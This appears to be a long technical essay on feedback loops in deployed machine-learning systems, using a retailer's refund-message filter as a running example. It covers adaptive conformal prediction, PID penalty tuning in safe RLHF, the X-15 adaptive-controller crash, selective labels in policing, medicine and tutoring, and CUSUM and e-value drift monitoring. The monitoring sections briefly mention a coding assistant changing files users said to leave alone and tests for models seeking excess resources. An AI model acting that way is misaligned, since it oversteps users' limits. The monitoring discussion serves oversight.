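The target is the acceptable share of misses, here 0.1. The current α is the share the method aims for, and "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α, which widens the next range, and a hit raises α slightly. In a simplified case without noise, Gibbs and Candès show that each update multiplies the error by 1 − cγ, where c is how strongly the real miss rate responds to α. This is the filter's loop with no delay and with cγ in place of kg.

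The guarantee is that after T forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(first α, 1 − first α) + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof is short. When α falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next forecast can't miss and α rises. When α exceeds 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast must miss and α falls. This keeps α between −γ and 1 + γ. Because each step changes α by γ times the gap between target and outcome, the sum of those gaps is also bounded, so their average approaches zero as T grows.

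Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with γ set to 0.005. Over two-year windows, its coverage stayed about as close to 90 per cent as chance allows. A version with a fixed α strayed far from 90 per cent for the four stocks they show, which they picked out of twelve because the fixed version failed on them. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version's ranges for Fannie Mae missed far too often.

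The formula gives much weaker assurance than those results. With γ at 0.005 and a starting α of 0.1, it allows the share of misses to be 18 percentage points off after 1,000 forecasts. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts that to about 2 points. Larger steps therefore improve the guarantee, but Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps make the ranges oscillate between too wide and too narrow.

If γ is far too large, the method can miss exactly one time in ten and still produce worthless forecasts. With γ at 10, a hit adds 1 to α and a miss subtracts 9. Suppose α starts at 0.1 and the first forecast hits. Then α is 1.1, the range is empty and the second forecast misses. Now α is −7.9, and the next eight ranges include every possible value, after which α is back at 0.1. When outcomes arrive late, α moves further outside the interval before it turns back, but the guarantee on the long-run average miss rate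 still holds.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The retailer's filter has the same problem. At kg = 1 and a delay of one, the rate runs through 30, 20, 10, 10, 20 and 30, which averages exactly 20. On days when the rate is 10, the filter blocks refunds that the company owes, and being more lenient on other days doesn't help those customers. A monthly report should therefore include the month's highest and lowest thresholds as well as the average rate. A wide gap between the two thresholds reveals the swings, and they contain no counting error because the program sets them.

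### Penalty weights that overshoot

Training can contain a similar loop. Earlier, the retailer's reward was R = T − λM, with a fixed weight λ on the monitor's score. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit on the average cost, such as the rate of violations, and the software adjusts λ during training. It raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

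In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel identify this rule as integral control, in which the correction is the running total of past errors. The total keeps growing while the cost is too high, so λ is at its peak when the cost falls to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below that limit. In one of their simulated robot tasks, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training.

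Their remedy is the PID controller, which is standard in industry. It adds a proportional term (P) and a derivative term (D) to the integral term (I). The proportional term depends only on the current error, so it vanishes as soon as the error does. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so the penalty can increase before the cost passes the limit.

A small example shows the effect of the proportional term. Suppose the violation rate stays constant when λ is at its holding level, where the penalty exactly balances the reward for breaking the rule. Each unit of λ above that level cuts the rate by one at every update. The limit is 20, and the integral term adds each error to λ in full. The last column also includes a proportional term equal to half the current error.

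| Updates made | Rate, integral term only | λ above or below its holding level | Rate with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +10 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | +10 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 | 19 |
| 4 | 20 | −10 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| 6 | 30 | +10 | 20 |

With the integral term alone, the rate is on target after one update but λ is still 10 too high, and the cycle never ends. The loop oscillates even though its measurements are current, because the model takes time to respond. In Stooke and colleagues' equations, the proportional term adds directly to the damping, whereas the derivative term may itself cause instability.

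They report better results than earlier methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and less sensitivity to the choice of settings. Settings may matter more when there are several limits at once. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID method on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings kept the constraint costs reasonably steady near their limits. An operator with separate limits for refund promises, privacy and abusive language should expect the same difficulty, because training that reduces one kind of violation can increase another.

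Work on language models damps these swings in other ways. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that standard methods for training on human feedback under constraints use the plain integral rule, and proposes an "optimistic" update instead. In the usual form of such an update, the software adds twice the latest error and subtracts the one before. Over many updates, these changes add up to the running total of errors plus one extra copy of the latest error, so the update combines an integral term with a proportional term.

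*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its expected harmfulness under a threshold, and caps the penalty weight. The cap limits the overshoot, but violations will continue if the model needs a heavier penalty to comply.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving weight with a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds the limit. The paper argues that the guarantees for moving weights apply only to an average over training, and that developers can't average the parameters of a large model. If a training run swings between lax and overcautious behavior, the one version released may come from either phase. With a fixed penalty, someone has to choose the weight in advance, using the kind of expected-reward calculation that the retailer needed for its classifier.

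### Controllers that tune themselves

The filter program never changes k, but a program could raise k when corrections seem too weak and lower it when the rate starts to swing. One of the three X-15 rocket planes carried an adaptive controller of this kind, the MH-96, built around 1960. The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces, the aircraft's g, varied enormously. The MH-96 increased its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate very slightly, then held the gain there. In effect, it kept kg near the limit without anyone having to know g.

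The method worked well for years. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the aircraft made 65 flights with the controller, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights outside the atmosphere. But the MH-96 depended on detecting the slight oscillation, and several things could hide it. Slack in the mechanical linkage absorbed small movements, so the gain could drift above the limit until a larger disturbance set off shaking. Large pilot commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose when it should have fallen.

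The control surfaces also couldn't move faster than 26 degrees per second, so they lagged when the controller commanded a faster rate. The lag acted as an extra delay, which lowers the limit on kg. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died in this aircraft. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) describes the sequence of events. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the electrical system. Adams lost reliable control, drifted off heading and entered a spin at high altitude. He came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft broke up after another 17 seconds.

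Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from this oscillation and say the electrical fault started the accident. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Under an extremely high workload, Adams apparently forgot to disengage it when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

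Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more weight on a mismatch between the aircraft and the controller's model of it. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their reconstructed MH-96 could not compensate for it. A modern adaptive controller completed the same flight, and they conclude that it would have made all 200 or so X-15 flights safe. This is a lot to infer from a simulation in which the size of the fault was assumed and the aircraft never came out of the spin, although the real one did. The two accounts still agree that the controller's method of adjusting itself was no longer valid in the conditions it met.

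Engineers could have predicted the oscillation with mathematics available at the time. According to Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, designers who relied only on simulation might not have found it (NASA, 2015). For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA added a simple adaptive part to a conventional controller with fixed gains. This part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its course and weakens it when unwanted oscillation appears. If the adaptive part does little, the rocket still has a controller that engineers have analysed by ordinary methods.

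Self-tuning can also fail in a clean simulation, without the pilot, fault and old hardware involved in the X-15's problems. By 1980, theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable, assuming the designer knows the basic structure of the system. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. Their controller was designed for a simple system that responds at one speed. The simulated system also had a much faster response, which dies away quickly and which a designer might reasonably ignore.

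Rohrs and colleagues set a controller to hold the output at a constant level and added a small regular disturbance. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's internal gains kept drifting until the system became unstable. The gain drifted because the controller updates it by multiplying the error by a measured signal and adding the result. The ripple appears in both the error and the signal, and the product of two similar waves has an average that isn't zero, so the gain keeps moving in one direction. A smaller disturbance slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The researchers found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

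A self-tuning filter could fail in much the same way. Suppose five promises in every 10,000 conversations use wording that the filter always scores at zero, and the retailer lowers its target to three. No threshold could bring the rate below five, so a program that raises k whenever an error persists would keep raising it for months. If a burst of promises that the filter does recognise then arrived, the program would correct far more strongly than anyone had tested.

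### Settings for the retailer's filter

The retailer should start by measuring g, which it can do by lowering the threshold a few points for a random half of conversations and comparing the rates in the two halves. The delay is easier to find, but staff should use the longest that occurs in practice, since reviewers who are usually one day late may be two days late after a holiday. Setting kg to half the limit for that delay keeps it within the limit even if g doubles. For a delay of two days, kg would be about 0.3. If a day's results are missing, the program should leave the threshold unchanged that night.

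Waiting longer between updates often works better than taking smaller steps. Suppose results arrive two nights late and the error is 10. If the program moves the threshold every night, using the largest kg that avoids overshoot, the error is 2.4 after six nights. If it moves the threshold every third night instead, it has a result from the current setting each time, so there is no effective delay. It can then use a kg of 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.4 over the same six nights. The disadvantage is that a new problem may wait three nights for a response. Cursor can update its coding model every five hours because most of its users react within an hour.

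A dead band is a range of errors that the program ignores so that it doesn't react to random variation. If the true rate is 20, the nightly count will typically vary by four or five in either direction, and a program that corrects every change creates real swings in the rate. With no delay, the standard deviation of these swings is about 3.7 promises with kg at 0.8, against 1.5 with kg at 0.2. Ignoring errors of up to 9 would remove most of the swings. But a dead band doesn't make an excessive kg safe. In the run with a delay of two, the rate would still swing from 30 down to 6, up to about 40 and then down to zero. A dead band also hides small errors, as the slack in the X-15's linkage did, so a quiet filter is not a reason to raise k.

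Limiting how fast the program can move the threshold contains the damage if the other settings are wrong. In the run with a delay of two, a limit of one point a night stops the swings from growing. The rate still swings between about 16 and 24 for as long as the program runs, but staff have time to notice.

The limit must apply inside the program's calculation. If a separate safeguard holds the threshold back while the program keeps adding up corrections as if they had taken effect, the program will continue to push in the old direction long after the error has changed sign. The X-15's engineers dealt with a similar mismatch by slowing the controller's output to the speed of the control surfaces. The modern controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated subtracts the part of the error that comes from such limits and adapts only to the rest.

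Finally, the program needs a fixed fallback threshold that staff have tested with the program switched off. If three successive swings of the threshold are each larger than the last, the program should return to the fallback value and alert the engineer on call. An automatic switch is better than telling the engineer to intervene, because the engineer may be as busy as Adams was.

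## Correcting for outcomes that enforcement prevents anyone from seeing

The retailer's nightly program counts the forbidden promises that got past the message filter. It doesn't count the legitimate refunds that the filter blocked, because reviewers read only the messages that customers received. If staff made the filter stricter, their records would show fewer forbidden promises but not any additional legitimate refunds it blocked.

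Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when a decision determines whether anyone can record them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a lender, who sees repayment or default only after making a loan, and an employer, who sees job performance only for the people it hired.

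A team that retrains on the cases it can see is using a sample that its previous model selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can ruin a model even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay a loan, but a tenth have one trait and the rest have another. The model has a single parameter, and at any setting above zero it accepts only the smaller group. They all repay, so retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum. This lowers the larger group's scores, even though the lender has never seen any of them default. Further retraining changes nothing, so the bad model is performatively stable on the data the lender sees. With labels for all applicants, retraining would have set the parameter to zero and the lender would have accepted everyone.

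### Two districts with almost the same crime rate

The crime records that keep sending patrols back to the same streets are selective labels too. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an officer who visits one of two districts each day, choosing at random in proportion to the incidents already recorded in each. A visit finds a crime with a probability of 10 per cent in district A and 11 per cent in district B. If visits were proportional to crime rates, B would get 52.4 per cent of them, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share approaches 100 per cent.

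In a simplified version, a department makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them in proportion to the previous month's incidents.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 31 | 54 | 946 | 5 | 104 |

District B has 10% more crime than District A. But B's incident count also reflects the extra patrols it received, so the ratio of B's count to A's grows by 10% every month. By month 31, the department has about 19 times as many incidents on record in B as in A.

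The original model keeps every record forever, which makes it much slower. From an equal start, A's records would have to grow about a thousandfold before B received two thirds of the patrols, so the proof describes a very long run when crime rates are this close. The model also doesn't work properly when crime rates are equal, because the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting records. If each district starts with one incident, every split is equally likely.

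Ensign and colleagues correct the records before the model learns from them. Suppose the department starts with 900 patrols in A and 100 in B, which find 90 and 11 incidents respectively. Without the correction, A would get 89 per cent of the next month's patrols. The correction discards each incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. This removes 90 per cent of A's incidents and 10 per cent of B's, leaving 9 and 9.9 on average, so B gets 52.4 per cent of the next month's patrols.

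Dividing each count by the number of patrols gives the same answer (90/900 is 0.10 and 11/100 is 0.11) without throwing data away. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have used since 1952. It weights each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed.

Simulations with data from Oakland, California, divided patrols between the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The top district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Its share converged to 100 per cent without the correction and to about the right figure with it. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial prediction program, by filtering its inputs without changing the program, although the predictions stayed noisy.

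Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the patrols go. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, and residents report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula gives B 53.6 per cent of the patrols instead of 100. But reporting rates vary by crime and by area, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if recorded rates don't follow true ones. The correction also can't help a district that gets no patrols, because there is nothing to reweight.

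### Patients who did not fall ill

Hospitals usually record the outcome, but a treatment may have changed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance. Such patients therefore go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0 per cent. In the other case, a model warns of septic shock, doctors treat the patient in time and no shock follows. The warning looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on that record will underestimate the danger next time.

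Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured such effects in simulations based on about 130,000 critical care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. In another scenario, a mortality model created after the hospital had used a model that predicted kidney injury lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. One team's model can therefore make another team's less accurate. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports the researchers' advice to track the people affected by predictions. Tracking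 them would at least let the next team know which records to treat with caution.

The loop also distorts evaluation when nobody retrains the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) identifies which accuracy measures remain valid despite this distortion. Suppose a model warns about 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 100 of those 200 would fall ill, as would 20 of the other 800. Staff treat all 200 and prevent 60 cases.

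| Measure | If nobody had acted on the warnings | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value: share of patients with a warning who fall ill | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity: share of ill patients who had a warning | 83% | 67% |
| Specificity: share of well patients who had no warning | 89% | 83% |
| Negative predictive value: share of patients without a warning who stay well | 97.5% | 97.5% |

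Only the negative predictive value is unchanged, because the model had no effect on the treatment of patients without a warning. This assumes that doctors see only the warnings, not the scores behind them. Negative predictive value is also a poor measure to rely on alone, since a model could do well on it by warning about nearly everyone.

Ansari and colleagues recover the other measures by adding back the prevented cases. If the treatment prevents illness in three out of ten such patients, 200 treatments prevent 60 cases. Adding these to the 40 recorded cases gives 100, and the positive predictive value is 50 per cent again. In their simulations, when the model had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65 per cent, while the corrected values stayed close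 to the truth. But the three-in-ten figure has to come from a causal estimate, which is right only if the hospital has measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that it has. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient.

### A tutor that sets work that is too easy

An automated tutor can fail to observe an outcome because it never asks the question that would reveal it. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated a tutor that matches exercises to its estimate of each pupil's ability. The abilities of all 10,000 simulated pupils are drawn from the same distribution. For a fifth of them, who represent pupils writing in non-standard English, the grader marks 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong.

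The tutor chooses exercises on which it predicts that half the answers will be right. Only 95 per cent of a misread pupil's right answers are marked right, so 52.6 per cent of all the pupil's answers must be right for half to be marked right (0.5/0.95). The tutor keeps lowering the difficulty until that happens. The marks then agree with its estimate, and the record contains no evidence that the pupil could do harder work. In the simulation, pupils learn most from exercises at their own level, so the easier work also slows their learning.

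After 100 exercises, the misread pupils had an average ability of 0.884 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.922 for correctly graded pupils. When the grader wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the misread pupils' correct answers, the gap grew from 0.038 to 0.147. The tutor greatly underestimated both groups. It put the misread pupils at 0.593 and the correctly graded ones at 0.682, so most of its error on the misread pupils came from being slow to notice progress.

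Setting a tenth of the exercises at a random difficulty barely helped, reducing the gap to 0.035. A targeted test reduced it to 0.003. Whenever a pupil's estimate had stayed well below the class's typical level for five exercises, the tutor set a slightly harder one, and a pass raised the estimate to that level. These tests also raised the correctly graded pupils from 0.922 to 0.975, so part of the benefit came from fixing the tutor's general slowness. The pupils failed about half of the tests, which real pupils might find discouraging.

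Little evidence supports the 5 per cent error rate. Kamalov and colleagues gave three small language models 40 correct answers, each written in both standard and second-language English. One model rejected two second-language versions of answers it had accepted in standard English, and the other two models rejected none. The size of the harm also depends on the tutor. With a better estimator, misread pupils fell behind only when the error rate reached about 15 per cent, although the tutor underestimated them at every rate above zero.

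### A filter retrained on its own blocks

Suppose the retailer retrains its message filter every month, labelling blocked drafts as forbidden and delivered ones as allowed. The company owes refunds on faulty goods even after thirty days, and this month the assistant correctly offers 100 of them. The filter blocks 60, so the new filter learns that such drafts are forbidden 60 per cent of the time. If it blocks whatever is more likely forbidden than not, it will block all 100 next month, and every such draft will be labelled forbidden in the following retraining. If the old filter had blocked only 40, the new one would let them all through, along with any forbidden promises in similar words. Either way, the filter will match its next set of labels perfectly, even though nobody has checked any of the drafts against the policy.

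Leaving out the blocked drafts avoids the false labels, but the filter then has no examples of what it blocks. Older data may not fill the gap. In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a method that reused data from earlier models did almost exactly as badly as training on only the latest accepted applicants, presumably because the earlier models had rejected mostly the same people.

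Unlike a lender, which has no repayment record for a refused loan, the retailer still has the blocked draft, and a person can read it and decide whether it broke the policy. The only thing missing is how the customer would have responded.

### Audits, weights and exceptions

Random audits of blocked drafts are therefore the retailer's best remedy. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 drafts in a month and the filter blocks 5,000. Staff read a random sample of 200 blocked drafts and find that 50 broke no rule. This suggests that 25 per cent of all blocked drafts, give or take six points, were legitimate, so about 1,250 legitimate messages never reached a customer. At two minutes a draft, the audit takes less than seven hours.

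Staff also read 950 of the 95,000 delivered drafts and find forbidden promises in two. Pooling the two samples would give an estimate of 13 per cent, far above the true rate, because staff read blocked drafts at four times the rate of delivered ones. Each blocked draft they read has to count for 25 drafts, and each delivered one for 100. This gives 3,750 forbidden drafts among the blocked and 200 among the delivered, or about 4 per cent of the total. Training for the next filter should use the same weights.

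Weighting makes the result noisier. Every forbidden promise found in the delivered sample adds 100 to the estimate, so finding two gives an estimate of 200, but the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700. Staff can narrow this range by reading more of the delivered drafts that scored just below the threshold and giving each of those a smaller weight.

Weights also rely on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states formally. Every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, and among cases with the same recorded features, that chance must not depend on the outcome. A fixed threshold breaks the first condition, because a lender who refuses everyone below a certain score never learns whether they would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that this violation is why an estimator that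 relies on such weights diverged in the lending simulation.

Human decisions often break the other condition. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that past decisions may depend on unrecorded information. If a loan officer lends to an applicant who explains a gap in employment and refuses one with an identical file who can't, the first applicant's repayment is weak evidence of whether the second would have repaid, but weighting would treat them as interchangeable. Without that information, the data can often give only a range for the answer.

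Random exceptions satisfy both conditions by design. The lender approves a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, records each one's chance of approval, and waits to see who repays. The cost is the extra defaults. If the retailer released one blocked draft in a hundred, it would send about 50 a month, and about 37 of them would be forbidden promises. Honouring those at £40 each would cost about £1,500 a month, in return for learning how customers respond. That might be worth doing once, to find out whether people read a vague phrase as a promise, but the retailer can answer most of its questions for less with the audit.

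Exceptions also need trustworthy labels. The tutor's random exercises went through the same biased grader as the others, which is one reason they achieved so little. Independent labels, such as the refund ledger or a second grader who sees only a corrected version of the pupil's text, address that error, but they tend to arrive late and cover only some cases. For example, some customers whose valid claims the filter blocked may call to complain, but many will give up.

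### When random exceptions are unacceptable

Medicine has the most developed debate on this, because some researchers want hospitals to withhold a model's scores from a random "hold-out" group of patients and retrain on that group alone. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare two models. SPARRA predicts whether someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. A family doctor who doesn't receive the score can still examine the patient and offer every treatment, and any harm is likely to be small and slow. They think a hold-out group could be justified there, even without individual consent. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, some of whom may need life-saving treatment within minutes. They argue that withholding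 its alerts at random would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

An inaccurate score also does the most damage where withholding it would be most dangerous, so a hold-out group is often most needed where it is least acceptable. Asking for volunteers doesn't solve this, because very ill patients can't give meaningful consent and volunteers differ from other patients, which biases the retrained model. Chislett and colleagues see more promise in choosing whole hospitals or regions at random, so that patients in one place receive the same care, but care then differs between places, and the sample may still be unrepresentative.

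Much the same test applies outside medicine. An operator should not make random exceptions if a wrong one could cause serious or irreversible harm, or harm someone who has no say in it. The retailer can afford to honour a few mistaken refunds. But if its filter also blocks messages that contain another customer's address, it should never release one of them as an experiment. Staff can still read and label a random sample of the blocked messages.

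Where reading isn't enough, operators can use the causal correction by Ansari and colleagues if they have a good estimate of what the intervention prevents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions as substitute labels where the experts consistently agree. This takes little extra work and puts nobody at risk, but if the experts share a prejudice, the model will learn to reproduce it.

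Valdrighi and colleagues instead set limits on what the missing outcomes could be. Suppose applicants with a certain credit score repay 70 per cent of the time, and the lender is confident that the rate changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of score. An applicant scoring one unit lower then has a 55 to 85 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender trains the model to do well even if the least favourable figure in that range is the true one. In their simulation, this method came closer than any other to the model trained on every applicant's outcome.

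An operator can't estimate the 15 points from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the figure from a small group accepted at random. An operator who can't accept even a few applicants this way would have to use other data, such as records from before the model was in use, and widen the range to allow for what has changed since.

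## Detecting drift while the system keeps changing

A random audit estimates how often the retailer's assistant breaks a rule in a given month. A higher figure the next month doesn't by itself show that the assistant has got worse, because two samples from an unchanged assistant will rarely give the same figure. Drift is harder to detect in a system that retrains every few hours, because no version stays in use long enough to be measured well.

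### What to compare the system with

The easiest baseline to run is a set of test prompts that staff fix before release and give to every new version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks such a set by asking each model every question twice. Because the model hasn't changed in between, any difference is noise. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needs, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

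Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that a test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this was about 3 points for one small model and 8 to 11 points for another whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, and rewordings of old questions don't count as new ones. Staff who report "no drift" should therefore say how much drift they could have missed.

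Another baseline is an archived version of the model, which staff run beside the current one on the same inputs. Reproducing past behaviour takes more than the saved weights. Alenezi also lists the code, the data, the definitions of the data's features, the prompts and the software environment. A customer of a hosted model can't save all of these. For example, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a 2026 study, used a model name whose weights and configuration the supplier promises not to change. Yet the model used its thinking mode on 59 per cent of attempts in June and on every attempt in the configuration that the study later recovered.

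An archived model also helps check the measurement setup. If its score on the frozen prompts changes, the cause must be the grader or the software that runs the model.

Neither baseline shows what customers are asking for now, so staff also need a held-out measure based on a random sample of real traffic. The sample should include blocked drafts, weighted as described in the last section. OpenAI looks for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and inspects those for misbehaviour, without making mood a training target. This is a good way to find problems, but staff can't simply include conversations chosen this way when estimating how common violations are.

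### Adding up small excesses

Suppose a developer retrains a coding assistant every five hours, as Cursor does, and reviewers audit a random sample of each day's outputs. Normally 2 per cent of outputs break a rule, for instance by changing files the user said to leave alone. One day the rate rises to 3 per cent and stays there.

With 100 audited outputs a day, the sampling error is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rise in the violation rate. Looking at each version separately would not reliably detect the rise either, because each version has only about 21 audited outputs, and two in three versions would show no violations.

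The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence across days. For 100 outputs a day, it works as follows.

1. Choose the rise that matters, here from 2 to 3 per cent, and take the midpoint, 2.5 per cent.
2. Each day, count the violations, subtract 2.5 and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

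At the normal rate, the total falls by half a violation a day on average, so it keeps returning to zero, but at 3 per cent it rises by the same amount.

Staff choose the limit by deciding how often they can tolerate a false alarm. The false-alarm interval is the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by David Siegmund for both. Let δ be the rise divided by the daily sampling error, and let b be the limit divided by that error, plus 1.166. Then

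false-alarm interval = 2(e^(δb) − δb − 1) / δ²

detection delay = 2(e^(−δb) + δb − 1) / δ²

The table sets the false-alarm interval to 365 days. With 1,000 outputs a day, staff subtract 25 violations instead of 2.5.

| | 100 audited outputs a day | 1,000 audited outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily sampling error | 1.4 points | 0.44 points |
| δ | 0.71 | 2.26 |
| Limit for the running total | 7.4 violations | 8.3 violations |
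| Detection delay | 14 days | 2.3 days |
| Five-hour updates before the alarm | 68 | 11 |
| Delay if staff judge each day on its own | 51 days | 3.3 days |

The last row shows a rule that raises an alarm whenever a single day's result is bad enough, with the same false-alarm interval. Adding up evidence across days helps most when each day's sample is small. But even with 1,000 audits a day, the developer releases 11 more versions before the alarm, and each may have learned from data that faulty versions produced.

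These delays are averages for a sudden rise of exactly the expected size. If the rate rose only to 2.4 per cent, the alarm would take about two months with 100 audits a day. The formula also assumes that daily counts follow a normal distribution. With two violations expected a day, days with very high counts are more common than a normal distribution predicts, so false alarms would come more often than once a year. Staff should simulate the real counts before they set the limit.

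Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, points out that a team checking every hundredth output may have to wait 99 outputs after a change before it sees any evidence. The team can watch the inputs for free, so it can shorten this delay by auditing heavily whenever the inputs start to look unusual.

Unusual inputs alone do not justify an alarm. Cao applied a model built on income data from California to two places whose inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota. A harmless change in the inputs can also cause the trigger to flag nearly every output for audit. Some regular audits have to continue because behaviour can worsen even when the inputs stay the same.

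### Tests that staff can check at any time

Many teams use an ordinary significance test to compare recent results with a baseline, and repeat it whenever new data arrive. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, explains that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated forever. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated such a test at the usual 5 per cent level along streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams.

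A test that is valid at any stopping time controls this error however often staff check the results, and it can be understood as a series of bets. Staff start with an imaginary £1 and bet on each audited output, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were 2 per cent. A violation multiplies their money by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and a clean output multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2 per cent or less, they can't expect to gain, and the chance of the £1 ever growing to £20 is at most one in twenty, by Ville's inequality.

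This simple version is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 100 normal days with 100 audits each, the £1 has shrunk so much that it would take about 88 days at 3 per cent to win it back. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) avoids this with a method that amounts to topping the money up to £1 whenever it falls below that. This is the CUSUM again, with multiplication in place of addition. With topping up, a false alarm will come eventually, but if staff settle the bets once a day and raise the alarm at £365, false alarms are at least 365 days apart on average.

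That guarantee holds as long as each output's chance of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 2 per cent. It needs no simulation and does not assume that days are independent, which matters in a feedback loop because today's model depends on what yesterday's model did. The delay is longer, though, at about 26 days instead of 14 with 100 audits, and 3.4 days instead of 2.3 with 1,000.

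Each measure added to a dashboard brings more false alarms. With twelve measures, staff can keep the guarantee for the whole dashboard by raising each limit twelvefold, to £4,380. The delay with 100 audits then grows from 26 to about 37 days, so it is better to leave out measures that nobody would act on.

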